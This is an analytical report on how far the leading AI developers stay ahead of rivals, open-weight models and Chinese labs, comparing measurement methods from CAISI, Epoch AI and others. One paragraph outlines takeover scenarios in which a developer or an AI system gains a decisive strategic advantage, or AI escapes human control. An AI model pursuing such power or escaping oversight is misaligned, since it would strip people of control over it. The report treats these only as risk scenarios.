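# How far ahead is the leading AI developer? Measured leads over rivals and open-weight models, 2023–2026

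## What does it mean to be months ahead in AI?

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks across many subjects. Each company replaces its best model every few months, and its rivals usually match the new model some time later. The number of months between the model's release and a rival's matching it is now the common measure of how far ahead a developer or a country is. A US government office uses this measure for Chinese models, research institutes use it for models that anyone can download, and journalists often use one figure for both. The figure's meaning depends on which models are compared and on how much of their work the developers let outsiders test.

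### Frontier models and their followers

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest measured general capability at a given date. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, was one in November 2026. It took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines many tests into a single score, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Models soon fall behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, with about 126 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a similar combined score from the research institute Epoch AI. GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models of March 2026, has about 146.

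Published leads compare only released models. Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the gap between two companies' internal models could be larger or smaller than the published one.

Fable 5.2 is also a closed model, which customers can use only through a service. They pay $8 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they send and $40 for each million they get back, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run a model without going through its developer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the weights for public download. The Chinese company Moonshot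 AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026.

Open-weight is a weaker claim than open source. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, are also public, under terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must include, according to the report. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight models, points out that companies often describe a release as open when they shared only the weights. Licenses also vary. Epoch AI's data separate unrestricted weights from weights for restricted or non-commercial use, and put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, in the restricted group.

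Evaluators compare the capabilities of models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In one benchmark, PortBench, a model is given a command-line program and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, developed PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so AI developers cannot train their models on them. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model scored 44 percent on PortBench, compared with 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the two models scored 74 and 81 percent, respectively.

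So the gap between two models can be 34 points or 7, depending on the test, and sometimes their order reverses. Amazon (2026) reported that its open-weight model Ergo beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 74.2 to 71.3, but lost 65.4 to 85.3 on software tasks from Amazon's own work, which the company had kept out of training. Amazon ran both tests itself and had an incentive to favor Ergo, so the loss is stronger evidence than the win. Measuring general capability requires combining many benchmarks into an index, as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI do.

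A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's earlier level within months, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the day its weights came out, the model was on par with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier by the count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and moved ahead again. *Beyond the Binary* describes the same pattern in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic released closed models that were much better than their predecessors, and the Chinese company DeepSeek shortly afterward updated its open-weight R1 and came close to them again.

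### Three comparisons under one name

Public debate often conflates three comparisons that can have different answers. The first is between the leading developer and its closest rival. In November 2026 the main contenders were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all released new flagship models within ten days of one another. Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. All three companies are American and all their new flagships are closed, so this comparison doesn't depend on nationality or openness. It is the most relevant comparison for anyone worried that a single company could pull away from all the others.

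The comparison of closed and open-weight models uses the best model of each kind, whoever made it. It helps show how long companies can monitor customers who use a new capability, refuse their requests or cut off their access before people can run something equivalent on their own machines. Closed models can stay ahead for years while first place passes from one company to another, so a long gap between closed and open-weight models is not evidence that any one company is far ahead of its closest rival.

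The third comparison groups models by their developer's country, in practice the United States or China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Governments have policies that depend on this gap. For instance, the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules for data centers that rent computing capacity to Chinese firms. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, links this change to delays at Chinese developers.

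The gap between Chinese and American models is easy to confuse with the gap between open-weight and closed models, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese and the closed frontier is American. A test of DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5 therefore measures both gaps at once, although the overlap between them is far from complete.

| Developer's country | Closed models | Open-weight models |
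|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Ergo (Amazon), gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
| China | Qwen3-Max and Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek), GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
| France | Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral AI) | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) |

Alibaba, which built much of its reputation on downloadable models, launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November 2026. OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Mistral, which is neither American nor Chinese, released the weights of Large 4 the same week Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

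Epoch AI separates the questions by sorting the models in a single index two ways, by whether the public can download them and by where their developers are based. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b belongs with the followers under the first sorting and with the leaders under the second. The Tom's Hardware article confuses the two comparisons. It begins with an estimate by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, but a few paragraphs later it presents the same number of months as the gap between "Eastern and Western" AI.

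So far this slip has had little effect on the numbers, because the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model have lately been the same or nearly so. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the closed Qwen3-Max scores 145.28 and Alibaba's best open-weight model 145.26, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In late 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led both groups. This could change. If Alibaba's closed models pulled clear of Moonshot's open ones, China would be closer to the frontier than open-weight models are. The reverse would be true if Amazon or another American company overtook Moonshot with an open-weight model. Ergo is already close, with 323 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 on the index that Raschka uses.

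### Time gaps and score gaps

Even when everyone agrees on which models to compare, "ahead" can refer to a time gap or a score gap. The time gap is how many days or months earlier the leader reached the follower's current level. The score gap is the difference between their scores on the same date, and it can shrink while the time gap grows, or the reverse.

In an invented example, a leader releases models that score 100 in month 0, 110 in month 6, 140 in month 12 and 142 in month 24. A follower releases models that score 100 in month 8, 110 in month 12 and 140 in month 24.

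| Month | Leader's best score | Follower's best score | When the leader reached the follower's score | Time gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 110 | 100 | Month 0 | 8 months | 10 points |
| 12 | 140 | 110 | Month 6 | 6 months | 30 points |
| 24 | 142 | 140 | Month 12 | 12 months | 2 points |

Between month 8 and month 12, the time gap shrinks by two months, but the score gap grows by twenty points because the leader has just made a large jump. A reporter in month 12 could correctly write that the lead was narrowing or that it was widening. Over the following year the leader barely improves. The follower ends up two points behind, but the time gap has doubled because the follower has only just matched a year-old model. The table also shows that the time gap doesn't predict how long the follower will take to match the leader's current score. In month 12 the follower is six months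 behind, but it needs another twelve months to reach the leader's latest score of 140.

For actual models, too, a lag in months does not show how large the gap in scores is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, reached that level 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher.

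The time gap also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so two correct measurements of the same follower, taken a month apart, can differ by a month. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed in the meantime.

Score gaps have a different weakness because their size depends on the index's scale. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47, which is 28 percent lower. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka chose because it puts models from different years on a common scale, the same models have 368 and 337 points, a gap of 8 percent. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's annual AI Index report, put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart and called this near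 parity. But without knowing how many points a typical new model adds on that scale, a reader cannot tell whether 2.7 percent is a few weeks' progress or most of a year's. Months at least are the same unit on every index. The 2026 estimates of how far leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier range from about two months, in Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day, to about eight, in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

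### Why the size of a lead matters

Some arguments about catastrophic AI risk suppose that one developer, or one AI system, gets far enough ahead to overpower all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other power large enough for complete world domination. The holder could be a company or government that commands the system, or the system itself. Bengio and colleagues call the second case a loss of control scenario, where AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Whether a lead of a few months could grow that large depends in part on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts years or decades, a follower a few months behind reaches each stage soon after the leader does. If it lasts only days, the leader finishes before the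 follower starts, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

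## How are test scores turned into months?

In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). To express that gap in months, an evaluator has to find out when the best American model scored about 81 on the same scale. This is difficult because benchmark scores no longer separate new models once most of them solve nearly every task.

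Evaluators therefore usually combine many benchmarks into one scale covering several years, then find when the leader passed the follower's score. CAISI and Epoch AI build similar scales but date the follower's level differently. A simpler approach, threshold crossing, records when models reached fixed scores on individual benchmarks, without a common scale.

### CAISI's scale: the odds of solving a task

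CAISI's approach comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its formula for the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

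Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI finds the values that best fit a table of how each model did on each task. It can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. A model that solved 40 percent of a hard benchmark can rank above one that solved 70 percent of an easy benchmark, if enough other models were tested on both. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

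The scale is easier to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a given increase in θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports capability in points modeled on the Elo ratings used in chess. *AGI-Elo* (2025) gives player A's expected Elo score against player B as 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)), so a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. On CAISI's scale the opponent is a task, and 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

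DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 has 1260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93 percent of the time. The same calculation for easier and harder tasks gives very different gaps in percentage points:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
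|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Published benchmark scores understate the factor of 14. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 scored 46 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were only about four times V4's. A benchmark score averages over all tasks, including some that both models find easy and some that neither can do, and the stronger model gains little on those. The IRT fit separates tasks by difficulty, so it can recover a larger difference than the averages show.

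To convert scores to months, CAISI matched V4 to the American model closest in capability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's successive frontier models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI counted a model as frontier if it beat every earlier model from its country, and started the lines with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024. Using lines makes the estimate depend less on individual release dates, but it requires assuming that each country progresses at a steady pace.

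The margin of error in V4's score is 28 points, or only about two weeks of progress at the American frontier. This assumes that GPT-5 scored about 800 points, which would mean the frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 a month. Scores based on fewer tasks are less certain. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI (2026), had to estimate the cyber capability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and K3's confidence interval was wider than those of the other models.

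### Epoch's index and its catch-up rule

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses logistic curves, but Epoch fits them to scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the framework, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models soon go from failing most of the benchmark to solving nearly all of it. CAISI leaves out the slope and treats all tasks as equally sensitive to capability.

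Epoch AI first rescales every benchmark to run from 0 to 1, with random guessing at 0. On a test with four answer choices, where guessing gets 25 percent, a raw score of 62.5 percent becomes 0.5. Epoch then fits all models and benchmarks at once and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch says the points mean nothing by themselves, but it reports that at the index's launch, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organization METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

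Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new data can change the scores of older models. In October 2025, Epoch described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 data, those two models are 2.7 points apart. Score gaps from different editions of the index may therefore be on different scales.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capability rises in roughly a straight line over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates. If the pace varied wildly, a gap in points would be a poor measure of a gap in months.

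Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed in 2026 by calculating a gap for each day from January 1 to May 28. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date when the top-scoring model overall was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The gap was the number of days since that date, and it averaged four months over the whole period.

Epoch tests whether the difference between two models is significant by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the index. Repeating this many times gives each model a range of plausible scores. Epoch compares two models only within the same refit, so it calls the samples paired. If the open-weight model is ahead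 in at least 5 percent of the refits, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

Pairing matters because a random draw can raise or lower many models' scores together. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points in May 2026, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5's score of 158.2 falls inside that interval, but this doesn't show that the two models could be equally capable, because the draws that give Kimi K2.6 an unusually high score may well do the same for GPT-5.5.

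Kimi K2.6 also shows how much depends on the 5 percent. The table lists Epoch's scores for some of the closed models released before May 28, 2026.

| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Time before May 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 9.7 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 | 5.5 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 3.7 months |
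| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 159.4 | 1.2 months |

By score alone, Kimi K2.6 is better than GPT-5 but worse than Gemini 3 Pro, so the frontier had passed its level by November 18, more than six months earlier. Now suppose that Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in 5 percent of the paired samples, but beats the models of February 5 in less than 5 percent. Epoch's rule would then start the count in early February and give a gap of less than four months, because it uses a different standard for calling two models level.

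Epoch's average also rises, from four months to six, if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up to. As a rough check, open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which equals about six and a half months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year, as estimated by Epoch. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the score gap, 7 to 11 points, gives a range of roughly five and a half to nine and a half months.

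This check uses the same index, so it can't reveal a fault in the index, but it does show that six months is the better estimate of how old the followers' level was. Four months is the age of the newest level that the data cannot rule out. Readers who mistake it for the typical lag will think open-weight models are closer than Epoch's scores imply.

### Threshold crossing

Threshold crossing estimates the gap without a statistical model of capability. The evaluator marks fixed scores on a benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model reaches each mark to when the first open-weight model does. If the same two models are the first to reach several marks on one benchmark, the evaluator counts the time between them once. The estimated gap is the average of these times over many marks and benchmarks.

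OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, was the first model to pass several score thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same thresholds when it came out on January 20, 2025. For each of those, the gap was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

Raschka also puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, using a single index and one threshold, the open-weight model's own score. The lag runs from the first day a closed model scored at least that high to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. The index Raschka uses, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, is itself an IRT estimate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, so the two approaches are less independent than they look.

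The 130 days it took an open-weight model from DeepSeek to match o1-preview can be reported as the gap in January 2025 or in September 2024. The January figure is the backward-looking gap, the age of the level a follower has just matched. The September figure is the forward-looking gap, the time until followers match the current best model. Policymakers usually care more about the forward-looking gap because it is the time they have to prepare, but nobody can measure it until followers have caught up with that model.

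### How Llama 3.1 was both 16 months and 71 days behind

Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. It took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to an Epoch AI study reported by TIME. *LLaMa* (2024), a page of personal research notes, gives the same figure for the MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) tests. But Raschka puts the model only 71 days behind.

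Both numbers can be right because they count from different models. The 16-month figure starts with GPT-4's release in March 2023. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release on July 23, 2024, leads to May 13, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was almost certainly the first closed model to score at or above Llama's level on the Progress Index. By July 2024, Llama had also gone well past the original GPT-4, at least in programming, where it was 22 percentage points ahead on HumanEval, according to the notes.

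The 16 months are the forward-looking gap for GPT-4, the time open-weight models took to reach its level. The 71 days are the backward-looking gap for Llama. An average over all the thresholds a new model crosses includes older thresholds as well as the newest, so it tends to be longer than a count like Raschka's, which uses only the newest.

The 71 days also don't mean that Llama equaled GPT-4o. Raschka's rule picks the first closed model that was *at least* as good as the open one, and that model may have been clearly better. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used a different composite, an equal-weight average of four benchmarks. It found that open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which makes the forward-looking gap for GPT-4o about seven and a half months. Calling that a match is slightly generous, since V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o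 scored 95.5.

The choice of index can matter as much as the choice of clock. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb pairs the same DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which is older than GPT-4o, and gets a lag of 9.8 months.

### Biases in the methods

Random error in the scores shortens Epoch's gap. When the index is noisier, a weaker model more often wins 5 percent of the paired samples, so Epoch counts it as having caught newer closed models. If Epoch added enough benchmarks to measure every score precisely, its four-month gap would move toward six months even if no developer released anything.

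In threshold crossing, random error can lengthen the gap through the winner's curse, because the first model to cross a line is more likely than others to have had a lucky test. Suppose that many models have a true score of 48 percent, that their measured scores typically miss by 2 points, and that the threshold is 50 percent. Each model has about a 16 percent chance of crossing by luck. If the benchmark's owners test ten closed models, the chance that at least one crosses is 82 percent. If they test only two open-weight models, it is 29 percent. The recorded crossing date for closed models then tends to be too early, which makes the measured gap too long. Benchmarks do typically include more closed models than open-weight ones.

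Missing results have a similar effect. If nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a mark first, the measured gap keeps growing until a later model crosses it. An evaluator can exclude such cases, but must then judge what an untested model would have scored. In Epoch's data for the May 2026 estimate, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out for a month but had no ECI score, so Epoch could not count it as the best open-weight model. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the measured gap was too long for those weeks.

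CAISI's estimate of V4's lag depends on which benchmarks are averaged and how they are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, so abstract reasoning, with one listed benchmark, counts as much as mathematics, with three. V4 was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on the abstract reasoning test and at most 3 points behind on the mathematics tests, so a different weighting would have produced a different number of months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen them to make V4 look bad, but five equally weighted domains may still not be the right mix. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 included no abstract reasoning test, so its results are not strictly comparable with those for V4.

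Testing conditions also affect the result. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on several American models to reduce refusals. If those safeguards block any of the tasks, the versions on sale would score lower, and GLM-5.2 would be closer to them. CAISI also helped GLM-5.2 by using a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, where scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

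All three methods have the weaknesses of the benchmarks they use. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, which would make the measured gap too small. Changing the set of tests can also change the measured gap, even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late 2026, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware.

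Another problem is that an average of completed gaps leaves out those that have not yet ended. In June 2024, by TIME's account, open models had gone 15 months without matching GPT-4, but that wait would not have counted in any such average until Llama ended it in July. Sorting gaps by the leader's release date makes this worse. For closed models released in October 2026, only gaps of about two months or less can have ended by early December, so the latest gaps would always look short. Sorting by the follower's release date avoids this false trend, which is one reason to report backward-looking gaps, but it still leaves out the wait for a model to match the current leader. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for 24 days, and no open-weight model had matched it on Raschka's index.

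## How long has the leading developer stayed ahead of its closest rivals?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and it held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place from then through June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, for 98 days.

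These numbers describe models, so a change in first place doesn't always mean that one company overtook another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but in about half of those cases OpenAI had replaced its own best model with a newer one.

### Leadership by company

Epoch AI's table from September 2026 lists the developer, release date and score of every record-setting model. The periods below are calculated from that table through September 1, when Epoch downloaded the data.

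| Leading company | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | February 29, 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | April 9, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | June 20, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
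| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | September 1, 2026 (end of data) | 84 |

The leading company changed nine times. OpenAI led for 1,020 of the 1,267 days, or about 80 percent of the time, Anthropic for 16 percent and Google for 3 percent. OpenAI's median stay was 200 days, about four times as long as the median model's. (Epoch's two pages date Gemini 2.5 Pro six days apart. The earlier date, March 25, would move six days from OpenAI to Google.)

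A developer can stay in first place for a long time with only a small lead. A better measure of the lead is the forward-looking gap, which is how long the closest rival took to match each of OpenAI's records. The next table calculates this gap from the same data and lists the first model from any other company to score at least as high as each record.

| First model from another company to match | Release date | OpenAI records matched, with days since their release |
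|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 29, 2024 | GPT-4 (352) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 20, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (72), GPT-4o (38) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 20, 2025 | o1-mini (130) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 31, 2025 | o1 (104) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | o3 (216), o3-pro (161), GPT-5 (103), GPT-5 Pro (42) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 16, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (126) |
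| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (112) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (96), GPT-5.5 Pro (47) |

The median wait was 104 days, or about three and a half months. OpenAI was faster when it was behind, taking 40 days to pass Claude 3 Opus, 84 to pass Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 to pass Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 to pass Gemini 3 Pro. Although there were 17 leading models in 28 months, the ECI shows OpenAI usually ahead by a few months until mid-2026, with short interruptions.

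GPT-4 also held its 352-day lead when the frontier was moving more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models, which answer without a long stretch of intermediate work, improved by 6 points a year at the frontier. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the pace has been 14 points a year. At the old pace, 352 days of progress is a little under 6 points, which the frontier now gains in about five months. Today's leads are therefore shorter partly because progress is faster. GPT-4's lead was still unusual in points, because no model from another company came within 5 points of it before Claude 3 Opus.

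### How solid are these leads?

GPT-4 had led for a year when Claude 3 Opus overtook it by 0.3 points. Of the 17 records after GPT-4 in the September table, four beat the previous record by less than a point, and the median margin was about two points. Only o1-mini and o1 beat the previous record by more than six points.

The gap of less than one point between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 is smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. In the data behind Epoch's study of GPT-4's lead, the confidence interval runs from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5. The 90 percent intervals in the September table are narrower, roughly six points wide for each model, but they also overlap almost completely. Overlap alone doesn't prove a tie, but a lead this small is weak evidence that one model is better.

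Which of these two models was ahead depends on the edition of Epoch's index. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Epoch put it first with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, according to ProPakistani. In the data for the GPT-4 study, published a few weeks later, GPT-5.5 Pro led 161.3 to 161.0. By September Fable 5 led again, 162.5 to 161.7. The models had not changed, but refitting the index to new data switched their order.

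Google also had a brief lead that does not appear in later editions of Epoch AI's data. In the May 2026 edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 156.6 points and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two weeks earlier, has 155.9. On those scores, Google led for 14 days in February and March 2026, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, and the leading company changed eleven times rather than nine. In the later editions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores below GPT-5.3 Codex.

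Waiting times are just as fragile, so no single number in the second table is reliable. xAI's Grok 4 missed o3's score by 0.15 points in July 2025. If it had scored slightly higher, another company would have matched o3 after 84 days instead of 216. Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.09 points, which lengthened the wait from 56 days to 126.

Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change at the top, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. If a new model must beat the leader by at least one point, a crude version of that test, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 never lead. The leading company changes six times instead of nine, and OpenAI's share of the time in the lead rises from 80 percent to 90. This strengthens the finding that OpenAI usually led but weakens the claim that Anthropic took the lead in June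 2026.

Epoch has also changed how it estimates uncertainty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models, which are needed when their scores are this close.

### September to December 2026

Anthropic led over the summer but lost first place soon after the September table. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and two days later OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. This was the tenth change of leading company, and it came 86 days after Fable 5's release.

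Lee also scored the two models by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A company buying a model to write code in September would have had good reason to consider Anthropic the leader, regardless of the overall index.

For the rest of the autumn, the lead changed hands faster on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This index uses different benchmarks and weights, so its leads aren't directly comparable with those in the ECI series. In the ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, GPT-6 Astra had 57, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 55 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place from Opus 5.5 before the end of the month, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Anthropic took it back on November 9 with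 Claude Fable 5.2, so Google's lead lasted 13 days at most.

Fable 5.2 scored 65 at max, the highest of several effort settings that change how much computing a customer pays for. At the next setting down, the leading models are tied at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the GPT-6.2 Astra model that OpenAI released in November. At max, Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on the index, making it the most expensive of the 73 models in the cost comparison in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's charts, as thezvi describes them, show its models reaching most score levels at a much lower price, though OpenAI chose which charts to show. Fable 5.2's three-point lead at max could therefore reflect greater spending per task as much as a better model.

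The ranking varied by task in November, as it had in September. Fable 5.2 led on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, with 69.9 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 65.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Carbon scored 53.9, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 and Astra scored 41.4. These comparisons predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

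### Meta, xAI and Google as followers

Neither Meta nor xAI has ever held the ECI record in Epoch's table. The table gives each company's backward-looking gap, again calculated from the September data, on the day it released its latest model.

| Company | Latest model, August 2026 | ECI | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | First model at that level | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 161 days |
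| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 188 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 181 days |

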